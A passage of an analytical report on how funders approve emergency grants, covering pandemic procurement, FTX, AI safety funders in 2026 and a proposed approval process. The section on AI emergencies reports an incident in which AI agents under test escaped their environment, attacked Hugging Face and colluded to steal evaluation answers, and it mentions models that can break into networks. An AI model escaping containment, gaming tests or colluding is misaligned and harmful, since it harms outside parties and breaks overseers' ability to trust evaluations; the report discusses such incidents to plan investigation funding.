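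However, the Future Fund shows that paying in tranches, which protects a funder against a bad grantee, leaves the grantee at risk if the funder fails to pay. A charity that hires ten people after the first payment may have to dismiss them if the second never comes. A foundation whose donor could run into trouble should place the whole grant with an independent charity on the first day and release it from there in stages.

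**Information rights** let a funder see a grantee's accounts or inspect its work. When the British government paid companies to develop ventilators in 2020, it placed its own commercial specialists in the projects and had defence ministry analysts examine costs before it reimbursed them. Some suppliers also agreed to open their books or cap their profits, but others might have refused, and a desperate buyer has to accept a refusal. A foundation can include these rights in its standard agreement, along with a duty to report sudden problems, such as the departure of the project's leader.

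The right to inspect a grantee's records is useless unless somebody uses it. Reading the bank statements for one grant in five would do more good than collecting reports on every grant and not reading them.

British departments had to publish a notice of each contract within 30 days. By 7 October 2020, the health department had made 535 direct awards for protective equipment, and it missed the deadline for 504 of them. Scotland missed 80% of its deadlines and Northern Ireland about 15%, though Northern Ireland had only 48 contracts to publish. Officials said they had put buying equipment first. They also had to assemble each notice by hand from emails and several old computer systems.

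Hallett thinks earlier publication would have reduced suspicion that may have been unfounded. If competitors had seen in April that the government was paying a middleman well above the factory price, some might also have offered to sell for less.

A foundation can avoid the British delay by publishing part of the approval note instead of writing a second document. There will be exceptions, such as a grant to a laboratory whose location is sensitive, but the foundation can still publish the amount and the approver's name.

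Auditing a random sample can show how common problems are. The National Audit Office instead examined 20 contracts that already looked risky, many because of press coverage or complaints. That is a good way to find problems, but, as the auditors say, it does not show how widespread they are.

Suppose a foundation makes 100 emergency grants and five of the recipients misuse the money. If it audits 20 at random, it has about a 68% chance of finding at least one of the five. The foundation should always audit its largest grants and draw the random sample from the rest.

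Audits discourage misuse only if grantees who are caught face a penalty. Suppose a dishonest grantee takes $100,000 and faces a 20% chance of an audit. If the only penalty is to give the money back, the grantee still expects to gain $80,000. Removing that expected gain would take a penalty worth $400,000 on top of repayment. A foundation can't impose fines, but it can refuse future grants, tell other funders and go to the police. Losing access to several funders may be a large enough penalty for an organisation that depends on grants.

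**Review by people who did not approve the grant.** An after-the-fact review can't stop a payment. In December 2020 and January 2021, the British Treasury refused the health department's requests for retrospective approval of about £13 billion for protective equipment and £400 million for ventilators. The department had to record irregular spending in its accounts, which was embarrassing, but the spending decisions stood.

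Reviewers should be able to lower an approver's spending limit or require a second signature if they find that the approver ignored a conflict of interest or kept no records. Somebody also has to act on their findings. In 2025 the SBA Office of Inspector General was still reporting on the progress of 39 recommendations that were open when it published its fraud estimate two years earlier.

**Automatic expiry.** Emergency habits tend to continue after the emergency ends. The worst of the British shortage was over by June 2020, but in January 2021 the minister in charge of public spending, Stephen Barclay, was still complaining of "last minute or retrospective requests" from the health department. Safeguards often came too late to matter. The department had no effective anti-fraud strategy until 1 June 2020, and officials did not get better guidance on conflicts of interest until spring 2021.

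Fast approvals should expire on a set date, not when the emergency is officially declared over. A foundation that tied them to the WHO's declaration on COVID-19 would have kept them for more than three years, long after it had time for ordinary reviews. A 90-day limit would have covered the worst of the 2020 shortage. The board could renew fast approvals but would have to say why, and the renewal decision would be a good time to read the first reviews.

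### Judging a bet that failed

People who approve emergency grants may reasonably fear that reviewers will treat every failure as a mistake, and that fear can lead them to reject good grants. The $10 million grant in the earlier example gains $18 million on average, even though it fails three times in ten. An official who expects blame if it fails and no credit if it succeeds will still turn it down.

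Later reviewers do not have to behave this way, as the Inquiry's review of the British ventilator programme shows. In March 2020 the government expected a serious shortage and paid for several new designs at once. It later wrote off £143.1 million on designs and parts that it did not use. An expert witness told the Inquiry that the spending controls were "extremely limited". Yet Hallett concluded that the processes suited the programme's purpose, because it was trying to innovate and had accepted the risk of failure. The Treasury had acknowledged "very large spending risks" at the time and weighed them against the need to start production immediately.

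The same report criticizes the priority lane much more harshly, even for contracts that delivered usable equipment, because nobody could justify, then or later, trusting a supplier on the grounds that a politician had passed on its email.

Putting doubts in writing can also protect the person who approves a payment. In March 2020 officials asked Barclay to approve $20 million for a batch of protective equipment. His office replied that he felt "deep discomfort" about the lack of checks, but he approved the purchase because officials had told him that only two weeks of stock remained. On those facts his decision was defensible, and would have been even if the whole batch had turned out to be useless. Ten months later the department was no longer about to run out of stock, and the same haste was much harder to excuse.

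Hindsight is difficult to ignore, so the reviewers should read the original note before they learn how the grant turned out. They can then answer a few questions:

- What did the approvers know, and what could they have found out in the time they had?
- Did they say how likely the grant was to fail, and what they had left unchecked?
- Would the grant still have been worth making if their estimates were somewhat too hopeful?
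- Did they follow the rules on conflicts and records?

They should look at the result only after writing down their answers. This won't work for a famous success or scandal, but most grants are not famous.

Grant outcomes still matter when there are enough of them. Suppose an approver gives each of 20 grants a 70% chance of success, so about 14 should succeed. Twelve successes would be unremarkable, but if the grants are unrelated, the chance of eight or fewer is below 1%, and reviewers should conclude that the approver is too optimistic. The sample of decisions they review should include grants that succeeded, since luck can hide a careless decision, and some refusals, since an approver who never backs a failure is probably turning down too many good projects.

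Judging people by what they knew can still mean finding them at fault. The American auditors warned in June 2020 that the SBA had no plan for dealing with fraud in the Paycheck Protection Program, which had opened two months earlier and would take applications for almost another year. In Britain, the government's own counter-fraud specialists wrote in May 2020 that the question was "not whether, but how much". Officials in either country who neglected fraud after these warnings can't claim it was unforeseen.

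The charities that took FTX's money in the spring of 2022 have a better defence, since few people then suspected a fraud. A fair reviewer would ask whether they had looked at where the money came from and whether they could have survived giving it back, rather than why they failed to predict the collapse.

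## How AI safety funders decide in 2026

In 2022 the FTX Future Fund planned to give away at least $100 million in a year. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing disasters. Coefficient Giving explained in September that it thinks AI may transform the world within a few years, and that an organisation can do more with money it receives now than with the same money in two years. No outbreak or official declaration prompted the increase.

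### How much money there is

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. In September it expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Some of these grants cover several years, so grantees will not spend all of the money in 2026. One grant gives Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, $68 million over three years.

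Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a small grantmaking platform, covers 13 funders. Its estimates for 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion, compared with roughly $570 million in 2025. Both totals are rough and include some money twice, as when Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that then makes its own grants. Coefficient Giving provides more than half of the 2026 total. The next largest funders are the OpenAI Foundation, with perhaps $250 million; Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, with about $200 million; and the Macroscopic and Astralis foundations, with up to $100 million each.

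The figure for the OpenAI Foundation is the least certain. This charity owns about a quarter of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Taylor, in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, set a one-year spending goal in March 2026 as the foundation's chair. The sums in the news since then measure different things:

| Stage | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term commitment, with no deadline | $25 billion | October 2025 |
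| Goal for one year | At least $1 billion | March 2026 |
| Announced for particular programmes | $815 million | Late September 2026 |
| Approved in grant agreements | Over $750 million | Late September 2026 |
| Paid | Nearly $200 million | Late September 2026 |

The September figures come from Inside Philanthropy via Manifund. By early December the foundation had approved $1 billion in eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). The foundation's goal counts approved agreements, not payments, so it has apparently met the goal about four months early.

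Much of this money has nothing to do with AI safety. The foundation's first $100 million in science grants went to research on diseases such as Alzheimer's. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced at least another $125 million for health datasets, and *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) reported $50 million for 163 community groups. In June, Zaremba, the foundation's head of AI resilience, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants. "Resilience" includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as the safety of AI models. By 1 November the foundation had not published a list of these grants, so outsiders cannot tell how much went to model safety.

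The foundation could afford far more than $1 billion, which is about 0.6% of its holdings in OpenAI. Those holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and the foundation gave away only $41 million that year, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). American private foundations must generally pay out about 5% of their investments each year, which would be more than $8 billion here, but the OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation. To make grants that large, it would have to turn shares into cash, since it began 2025 with only about $14 million on hand.

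Other AI fortunes may add much more. Nan Ransohoff, who has run climate programmes at the payments company Stripe, estimated in mid-2026 that AI wealth could lead to between $37 billion and $100 billion of giving a year across all causes. If a tenth of the lower figure went to AI safety, that would be $3.7 billion, twice what funders expect to give in 2026.

Her critics doubt that the donors will give so much. Fewer billionaires have been signing the Giving Pledge, a public promise to give away most of one's wealth, and people who get rich young often give little for decades. But Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, sold shares to the public in autumn 2026. That should make it easier for its employees to turn their shares into donations, though they may not do so.

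### Faster approval at Coefficient Giving

Under its ordinary process, Coefficient Giving took one to three months to investigate a typical grant. In spring 2026, two staff members led a project to speed this up. They shortened investigations and dropped steps that caused delays, especially for grants that were clearly good enough. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator.

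By the earlier arithmetic on approvers, one approver is enough for grants that can only waste money, but some AI safety grants could do harm, for example by helping people build dangerous systems or by discrediting a policy through bad campaigning. Coefficient Giving describes a single approval as typical, so it may ask more people to approve such grants, but its September post does not explain when.

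The $10 million grant for a mathematicians' institute, which took 12 days, was probably an easy case. Jacob Tsimerman, who is setting up the institute, has won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, so Coefficient Giving did not need to spend weeks assessing his ability. It chose this example itself and did not give a new median time in the post.

The $160 million grant to Resolution is a harder case. Resolution is a new organisation, led by Geoffrey Irving, for research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). The grant is Coefficient Giving's largest for AI safety so far and nearly equals everything it committed to the field in 2024. Irving's record may justify a large first grant, but Resolution has not yet shown that it can manage money or hire well. It is unclear from the post whether the money will be paid in instalments, which would limit that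 risk, or how many people approved the grant.

Large grants have become much more common. Most of the grants above $20 million that Coefficient Giving has made to reduce global catastrophic risks were made in 2026. One of the largest will provide more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy.

The September post gives no error rate for the faster process, which is understandable because it is too early to know how most of these grants will turn out. It also gives no plan for reviewing the grants afterwards, which is harder to defend. Coefficient Giving could already have recorded which checks it dropped from each grant, so that someone could later compare those grants with ones that went through the longer process.

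Coefficient Giving has a more cautious way to fund new organisations. Under Project Tailwind, launched in September, founders can apply for $200,000 to $2 million at first, then for up to $20 million, and finally for up to $200 million or more. If founders have to pass through each stage, Coefficient Giving can see how a team handles a small grant before risking a large one. But it may let some founders skip stages, since it also wrote in September that it wants to "bet big from the start" when it is confident.

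### Funders that use outside judges

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lets several outsiders compete to persuade its donors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has funded it since 2019. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who also funds Coefficient Giving, joined him in 2026.

SFF appoints part-time judges, called recommenders, for each round (twelve in 2026). Each skims the proposals, studies the most promising and draws a curve for each applicant, showing how much good each further dollar would do. For example, a recommender might think a laboratory could use its first $500,000 very well, the next $500,000 fairly well and anything more hardly at all. Software converts the curves into grant sizes. At the end, the funders decide how much money to distribute according to each recommender's evaluations.

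With this system, an unusual project needs only one enthusiastic recommender, as at Fast Grants, and the funders can ignore a recommender they find unconvincing. But the curves are easy to get wrong. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, one of the 2026 recommenders describes a colleague whose curves showed every applicant gaining nothing from money beyond $1.7 million. The colleague changed some of the curves after a conversation. A recommender who appears to be that colleague replied that the figure made more sense in context.

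For urgent projects, SFF has about 40 "speculators", each with $400,000 to $500,000 to grant on their own judgement, much like regrantors. Their combined budget has grown from $4 million to about $20 million. They approved more than $8 million in April and May 2026, before the recommenders had finished. An applicant who receives one of these grants is guaranteed a place in the main round, so speculators also act as a first filter. The guarantee gives applicants a reason to ask for quick money even if their need isn't urgent.

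**Lightcone Commons** began in July 2026 as a quicker version of the same system. It belongs to Lightcone Infrastructure, which also runs LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. Outside evaluators advise the funders, who can join or leave at any time and don't have to commit money in advance. Invited "direct grantors" can pay a project at once, and the next round reimburses them out of the first money it allocates to that project.

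Suppose a direct grantor gives a team $100,000 in October. If the next round allocates the team $300,000, the first $100,000 refills the grantor's budget and the team gets the other $200,000. If the round allocates only $40,000, the grantor presumably gets back only $40,000. Grantors who often disagree with the evaluators would run out of money without anyone having to dismiss them. This provides a review of grantors' decisions after the fact with little extra work. But it also gives grantors a reason to back projects they expect the evaluators to like, and an emergency fund also needs people who notice what others have missed.

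The **AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund** depends almost entirely on one person, JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at BlackRock. He founded it in 2023 to fill urgent funding gaps with money from several donors, and it has made more than 150 grants. One person can decide faster than a committee, but nobody else in the fund is well placed to notice his mistakes or to take over if he falls ill.

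BlueDot Impact makes the smallest grants. Applicants for its Rapid Grants, worth up to $20,000, fill in a form that takes about 15 minutes and wait five days on average. By 1 November it had made 1,181 of these grants for about $3.5 million, or roughly $3,000 each. BlueDot takes 12 days on average to decide on grants of up to $200,000 for people changing careers.

The table compares these funders. Manifund, which also lets regrantors decide alone, is included for contrast.

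| Funder | Expected giving in 2026 | Time to a decision | Who decides | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | About $1bn | 12 days in one case; up to three months for open calls | Lead investigator and usually one other person | A database with large gaps |
| OpenAI Foundation (AI resilience) | Perhaps $250m | Not known | Not known | No list of grants by 1 November |
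| SFF | $64m | Five months; speculators are faster | Two funders, advised by 12 recommenders; about 40 speculators | A list of recommended grants |
| Lightcone Commons | About $45m | About ten weeks in the first round | Funders, advised by about 15 evaluators; direct grantors | Results of the first round |
| Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $40m | Not published | One person | Details of less than a tenth of the money |
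| BlueDot Impact | About $11m | 5 days for the smallest grants | Staff | About 70% of the smallest grants |
| Manifund | About $8m | Days | Individual regrantors | Everything, by its own account |

These funders differ more in their procedures than in their donors. Moskovitz provides about $29 million of SFF's $63 million main round, and he and Tallinn also both fund Lightcone Commons. If either man lost his fortune or his interest in AI safety, several of these funders would have less to give at the same time.

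### SFF's difficult 2026 round

SFF closed applications for its main round on 22 April 2026 and published its recommendations on 30 September, 161 days later. Recommenders expected to spend 30 hours each. *SFF is very suboptimal* says the work took much longer and the software was full of bugs. It also says applications were so long that recommenders often relied on AI summaries, and its author read none in full.

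Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which runs the process, disputed some of this. It said recommenders had to skim about 200 proposals, up from about 120 a year earlier, but form opinions on only 50. It also thought a shorter form would attract more careless applications. But even if each recommender worked 60 hours, that would be only a week and a half of full-time work, so most of the five months must have gone on something else, as in the ordinary foundations and the NIH's testing programme.

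Some of the delay came from an argument about who could stop a grant. SFC asserted its right to refuse grants it thought might do more harm than good. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) describes how SFC asked outside organisations for their opinions on 30 to 35 disputed proposals. Nine took part, and five chose to stay anonymous. SFC first told recommenders and speculators that this panel could approve or veto grants, but later admitted that it was only ever meant to advise. SFC's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged that the process had caused confusion and delay, and that SFC had refused some grants evaluators recommended.

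A separate veto for harmful grants is reasonable, but SFC made the mistake of defining it during the round, after applicants and recommenders had done their work. SFC also chose panel members from organisations it had recommended for funding or worked with before. Such organisations know the field well, but some may compete with the applicants they judge. SFC shares the number of votes for and against, but only its own staff and the funders see how each organisation voted. This helps members speak freely but makes conflicts of interest harder to spot.

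On 3 October, three days after the announcement, SFF withdrew its recommendation of a grant to the researcher John Wentworth. It said it had since learned of public statements by him that were "contrary to the values of SFF". He had already received a speculation grant, and the funders declined to pay the rest. SFF at least acted openly and gave a reason, but the case shows that an applicant can't safely hire people based on a recommendation alone.

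SFF recommended $63 million in 115 grants in the round, though it had expected to recommend only $14 million to $28 million. The freedom part of the round received $31 million instead of the expected $2 million to $4 million. Anyone who did not apply because the budget looked small could not have known it would grow this much.

Lightcone Commons closed its first round on 23 August, and at least one applicant had learned of its grant by 1 November, about ten weeks later. That is less than half the time SFF takes. In November, Lightcone Commons announced that it had decided the round and published the results. It hopes to hold a round every month and answer in two or three weeks, but it has not yet tested this schedule. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for proposals worth about $10 million, promises a final decision within eight weeks through a more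 conventional process.

### Grants missing from public lists

Coefficient Giving publishes a database of its grants, but many of the largest recent ones are missing. On 1 November, Manifund could not find the grants to Resolution, Redwood Research or Tsimerman's institute. These grants total more than $240 million, about as much as all 75 grants the database listed for 2026 in Coefficient Giving's main AI fund.

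Coefficient Giving has announced all three. It may add grants to its database only after its legal checks, which can take months for a new organisation. But a researcher who relied on the database would miss a large part of the funder's spending, and outsiders cannot work out which grants made up the $352 million in August.

Other funders have similar gaps in their public records. The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026, left about 123 of its 823 grants out of its public database. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, had published none of its grants by November. The Tactical Opportunities Fund's website has only a "coming soon" notice.

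The need for speed does not justify these gaps. Manifund answers in days and still publishes every proposal, and the OpenAI Foundation has had since June to name its AI resilience grantees.

### Too few grantmakers and too few organisations

The funders in Manifund's bulletin have the equivalent of about 140 full-time staff for AI safety. Each staff member would have to grant about $13 million on average in 2026, but the amount varies widely between funders. The OpenAI Foundation has named only three people on its AI resilience team, so each of them would have to grant more than $80 million if Manifund's estimate is right.

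Coefficient Giving, which considers itself short of grantmakers, wrote in September that it was hiring aggressively. By mid-October its careers page listed no open posts, possibly because it had filled them. It also moved one programme of small grants to BlueDot, which frees its own staff for larger ones. Funders can also hire from each other, but that does not increase the total number of grantmakers. The head of the OpenAI Foundation's science programme came from Coefficient Giving, and the leader of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme left for the foundation in July. By November, Schmidt Sciences had not named a successor or announced the results of two calls for proposals that were due in the summer.

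More grantmakers would help only if there are good projects left to fund, and the evidence on that is mixed. In July one small scheme, grantmaking.ai, received 581 applications for its $1 million and funded 33. Reviewers had endorsed 91, so at least 58 projects they endorsed got no money from the scheme. But these were small projects, with an average grant of about $30,000, and most could not have used $10 million.

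Coefficient Giving thinks the field has more promising projects than people to do them, which limits how much money it can use. Its grantmakers encourage strong organisations to ask for more, including money for computing and for salaries that can compete with those at AI companies. Organisations can spend a great deal on computing without hiring more staff. Higher salaries are worth paying if they attract people who would otherwise build more powerful AI, but they do much less good if they only move researchers between safety groups.

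Ransohoff argues more broadly that existing charities cannot handle the coming increase in donations, and that donors need to recruit founders from technology companies. Some readers replied that the United States already has more than 1.5 million charities, most with budgets under $500,000, and that $50 billion a year would pay for 200,000 grants of $250,000. This reply works for food banks and clinics, which know what they would do with more money. It does not help much with AI safety, because few of these charities could test an AI model or design a way to control one.

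New organisations take time to build, however much money they get. BlueDot grew from six people to 20 in six months and expects to reach about 50 in another year. If a research group could grow at the same rate, a funder that waited for an emergency would still need a year or more to get a team of useful size, which is a good reason to fund more groups early. But a group that triples in a year also needs managers, offices and accounts, and a grantmaker in a hurry may not check whether it has them.

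### Donors whose wealth depends on AI

The OpenAI Foundation is the non-profit that controls OpenAI (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*). It pays for research on the dangers of AI, but most of its wealth depends on a company that sells AI. A 1% fall in the value of its holdings would cost it about $1.7 billion, more than its grant goal for the year. If a grantee found a serious flaw in an OpenAI model, the foundation could lose far more than it had spent on the research.

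The foundation would not necessarily suppress the finding. Its stated mission is to make advanced AI benefit everyone, and unlike any other funder, it can use its control of the company to get problems fixed. Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, also knows the technology far better than most grantmakers. But grantees who test AI models may hesitate to criticise the company that their next grant depends on, and the people choosing those grantees have long ties to the company. Zaremba argues for independent institutions to evaluate AI models. The foundation could support this by publishing its grants and giving evaluators the right to publish without its approval. It gives community groups comparable freedom, allowing them to spend their grants on any company's AI tools or on none.

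Coefficient Giving has a different conflict of interest. It invests in some AI and biosecurity companies, and it also funds AI policy work that could make those companies more or less valuable. In October 2026 it announced that, by default, these shares go to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets, and that neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures keeps them. The charity reports that Coefficient Giving expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

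Giving the shares to a good charity removes the direct financial motive, but people who chose an investment will still want it to look wise. The donors may also own other AI investments. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both Moskovitz and Tallinn depend heavily on AI for their wealth. Astralis avoids more of the problem by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees. It has more than a dozen donors, none of them dominant, but a larger funder would find it hard to replace AI fortunes this way.

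Relying on AI wealth also makes the money less secure. Chen asked how likely leading AI companies are to lose most of their value, say 80%, within two years. One commenter reported an estimate of 10% from the AI model Claude, but would have guessed higher. The 10% figure is only a guess, but even that chance matters to an organisation that has hired researchers on a three-year promise. Another commenter suggested that the loss might not matter much, because money for AI safety would be less valuable if AI had stalled. That may be true for the field as a whole, but the organisation would still have salaries to pay.

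## An emergency approval process for AI safety funders

An AI emergency could take several forms. An AI system might cause a serious incident, or developers might produce one far more capable than anyone expected. A government might become willing to act, but only for a few weeks. A major funder might collapse, as FTX did. Extra money would help immediately in some of these cases but make little difference in others.

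### What money can change, and how soon

| Emergency | Within a week | Within a month | Within a year | Can organisations use the money? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incident | Computing, travel and lawyers for investigators | A first independent report | More trained investigators | A few can, but they have few experienced people |
| Jump in capability | Existing tests on the new model | Help for people the model endangers | Harder tests | Testers can; most AI safety groups don't protect the public directly |
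| Short policy window | Publication of work already done | Polling, drafts and technical advice | New policy teams, too late for this window | Yes, but they often do the same work |
| Loss of a major funder | Salaries | Bridging grants | Mergers, orderly closures and some new donors | Yes, because they already have staff and plans |

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that quick money may do little after an incident. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a test. The agents took about 17,600 actions in two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, sent three researchers to work at OpenAI for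 six days, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that their 91-page analysis came out on 26 August, 48 days after the attack began and on the same day as OpenAI's own report.

The investigators took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of its computing credits, according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. Several foundations could have provided that amount within a day, but the investigators needed access more than money, and only OpenAI could grant it. METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. It accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.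 Over a year, funders could pay to train more investigators, since three people can't handle two such incidents at once.

After a jump in AI capability, a funder can quickly pay for tests that already exist, but harder tests take months to build. A funder that wants useful tests next year therefore has to pay for them now. In April 2026 an AI model completed a simulated attack on a weakly defended company network for the first time, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) then built a series of harder simulations. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models had solved the hardest one by December.

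During a policy window, new money mostly helps organisations present work they have already done. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the blogger gabsherm expects the US government to be willing to act on AI risk during only a handful of periods in the next few years. The Option Space, a blog that examined past disasters, concludes that international cooperation seems to depend on five conditions being in place before a crisis.

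Funders can also pay too many people to do the same thing. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model that can break into computer networks by itself, dozens of AI safety and governance organisations each followed the news, decided whether to respond and wrote its own response. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) says this led to duplicated work, missed opportunities and contradictory public messages. Founders Pledge, which directs donations from entrepreneurs, gave $301,600 to Future Matters, a Berlin non-profit that runs standing coordination groups for about 130 organisations.

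If 50 organisations each spent ten working days on Mythos, they used more than two years of one person's time. An emergency grant to each of them would have made this worse. However, Founders Pledge was explaining its own grant, and it does not name any missed opportunity. Some of the contradictory messages may also have reflected honest disagreement, which a coordinator should not hide. It would be enough for one organisation to collect the facts and let the others draw their own conclusions.

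Funders can support some urgent work in time simply by planning ahead. Founders Pledge and its members gave $700,000 to two groups that test whether AI models manipulate people. The money was meant to help the groups finish work before the European Union's AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, a date that had been public for about two years.

The need for quick money is clearest when a funder disappears. After FTX collapsed in November 2022, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited affected grantees to apply for funding. It aimed to answer within six weeks, or sooner if an applicant had a deadline. According to one applicant, the form asked for the proposal already sent to FTX's fund and told people not to write anything new, which is an easy way to save time.

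But Open Philanthropy also warned that it was raising its standards and expected to reject some applications, possibly a sizeable share. One reason was a fall in Meta's share price, according to *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (Karnofsky, 2023). Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in these fields, paused most new commitments from November until about the end of the year, just when FTX's grantees needed its support.

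Some readers wanted Open Philanthropy to guarantee that it would cover any money grantees had to return to the FTX estate. Another reader pointed out that people are more eager to sue someone who has insurance. An emergency fund should therefore be wary of publicly promising to cover such repayments.

### From preparation to final review

The process below is a proposal. Some evidence supports each part, but no funder has tested the whole process, and the amounts are illustrative.

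Several donors first transfer $120 million to an independent charity, because pledges to Ebola appeals arrived late and FTX's promises to grantees failed altogether. The charity holds the money in cash or government bonds, since shares in AI companies could lose their value in the same month as the emergency. Money held in reserve can't fund current work, which is a bigger drawback if Coefficient Giving is right that organisations can do more with it now than in two years. Anything left after three years therefore goes to ordinary grants unless the donors renew the fund.

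The charity then vets about 20 organisations. It checks their accounts and legal status, signs a standard agreement with each, and agrees a rough emergency budget. This removes most of the paperwork that took Coefficient Giving a median of 22 days even for American non-profits. Any organisation can ask for vetting twice a year, so that the list isn't mostly people the donors already know.

Each organisation also writes a page on what it would do in each type of emergency and what it would leave to others. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes that institutions exchange such "if-then" plans, including how they would make decisions. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, by someone with five years in emergency relief, also recommends drawing on disaster response, where organisations agree on protocols and communication channels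 beforehand.

The fund has a mixed trigger. The board names two people with different employers, and a deputy for each. Either can declare an emergency by writing down the reasons. A declaration also takes effect 48 hours after any of these public events, unless both people refuse in writing:

- a developer, a victim or a government agency confirms serious harm from AI outside the company that made it;
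- a developer or a government tester reports that a model has reached, or may have reached, the developer's highest danger level;
- a government announces an AI safety decision that it will make, or a deadline that will fall, within 90 days;
- a funder that provides more than a tenth of the field's money stops paying.

The list includes victims because Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. Official reports alone would also miss too many AI incidents. According to The Future Society's *AI Security Policy*, only California, New York and the European Union require companies to report them.

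These rules will cause some false alarms, which is acceptable because a declaration only lets the fund consider grants quickly, and a refusal leaves a record that a purely discretionary fund would lack. Each declaration covers one problem, sets a spending limit and expires after 90 days. The expiry is meant to prevent what happened in Britain, where the health department kept asking for rushed approvals long after its shortage had eased.

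Approval then depends on whether the work could hurt people and on the total paid to one recipient, so splitting a large grant into small ones doesn't make it easier to approve.

| Total to one recipient | If failure would only waste money | If the work could also hurt people |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $5m | Both named people | Both named people and an outside safety reviewer |
| $5m to $20m | Three members of a five-person panel | Three panel members and the safety reviewer |
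| Above $20m | Three board members, on evidence agreed beforehand | Three board members and two safety reviewers |

The safety reviewers can block a grant because it is dangerous but not because it is poor value, since extra vetoes reject good projects as well as bad ones. The second person should look for conflicts of interest and glaring faults, and leave the rest to the first. The earlier arithmetic slightly favours a single approver when only money is at stake, but it leaves out the chance that a lone approver has an undeclared tie to the recipient. Grants for policy work go to the panel whatever their size, because they may influence laws that affect everyone.

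Before signing, each approver declares any link to the recipient or to whoever suggested the grant, and a deputy replaces anyone with a close tie. Nobody on the panel may work for an organisation seeking the same money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund risked this conflict of interest when it consulted outside organisations in 2026.

The charity pays in installments and publishes the recipient, the amount, the approvers and their main reasons within 30 days. Before the emergency, the board appoints an outside reviewer, who examines every recipient of more than $5 million and a random fifth of the rest. The reviewer reads the original reasons before learning the results, and can lower an approver's limit. The board has to respond to the findings in public, because American auditors' recommendations on pandemic fraud were not fully carried out for years.

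### A $40 million request

Suppose three companies each have an incident like the Hugging Face attack within the same month. A testing organisation with 60 staff, already on the vetted list, asks for $40 million to investigate the incidents and keep a permanent team of 20 investigators.

| | Within 48 hours | Day 14 | Day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | $4m | $12m | $24m |
| Approval | Two named people | Panel | Three board members |
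| What it pays for | Computing, travel, lawyers and ten specialists on short contracts | A secure laboratory and 20 staff for a year | The team for two more years |
| What must happen first | Conflict declarations | At least two companies agree to give access, and the panel accepts the budget | The team publishes a first report, fills 12 posts, and an outsider reproduces a main finding |
| Most the funder can lose | $4m | $16m | $40m |

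If the companies refuse access, the panel stops the project on day 14. The organisation has probably spent well under $4 million by then and returns the rest. If the team gets access but nobody can reproduce its findings, the project ends on day 60 at a cost of up to $16 million. A dozen new staff may also lose their jobs, so the second payment should include three months' notice pay. After day 60 the whole $40 million is at risk, though the board could reduce that risk by paying the last $24 million in annual instalments.

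The expected losses are much smaller. As in the earlier example, suppose the project has a 30% chance of being bad. The panel catches half of bad projects, and the check on day 60 catches half of those that remain. A bad project then costs the funder $4 million half the time, $16 million a quarter of the time and $40 million the other quarter, for an average of $16 million. The expected loss is 30% of that, or $4.8 million, compared with $12 million if the funder paid everything on the first day.

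If the funder could do both checks before paying anything, the expected loss would be only $3 million. Paying in stages therefore costs $1.8 million more than waiting 60 days, and is worthwhile if delaying a good project costs more than about $43,000 a day. Waiting would also be less effective than assumed here, because most of the evidence on day 60 comes from the work itself.

**A new organisation.** Suppose the same request comes from three respected researchers who have just left an AI company and have no accounts, office or finance staff. If the chance of failure is 50%, the same schedule has an expected loss of $8 million. They also couldn't spend the money well, since even BlueDot, which grew quickly, added only 14 people in six months. The fund should pay $1 million through an established host in the first week. On day 60, the panel could add $5 million if the group has hired ten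 people and someone to manage its money. The other $34 million should go through the ordinary process. A brilliant group would start a little more slowly, but the fund could lose at most $6 million.

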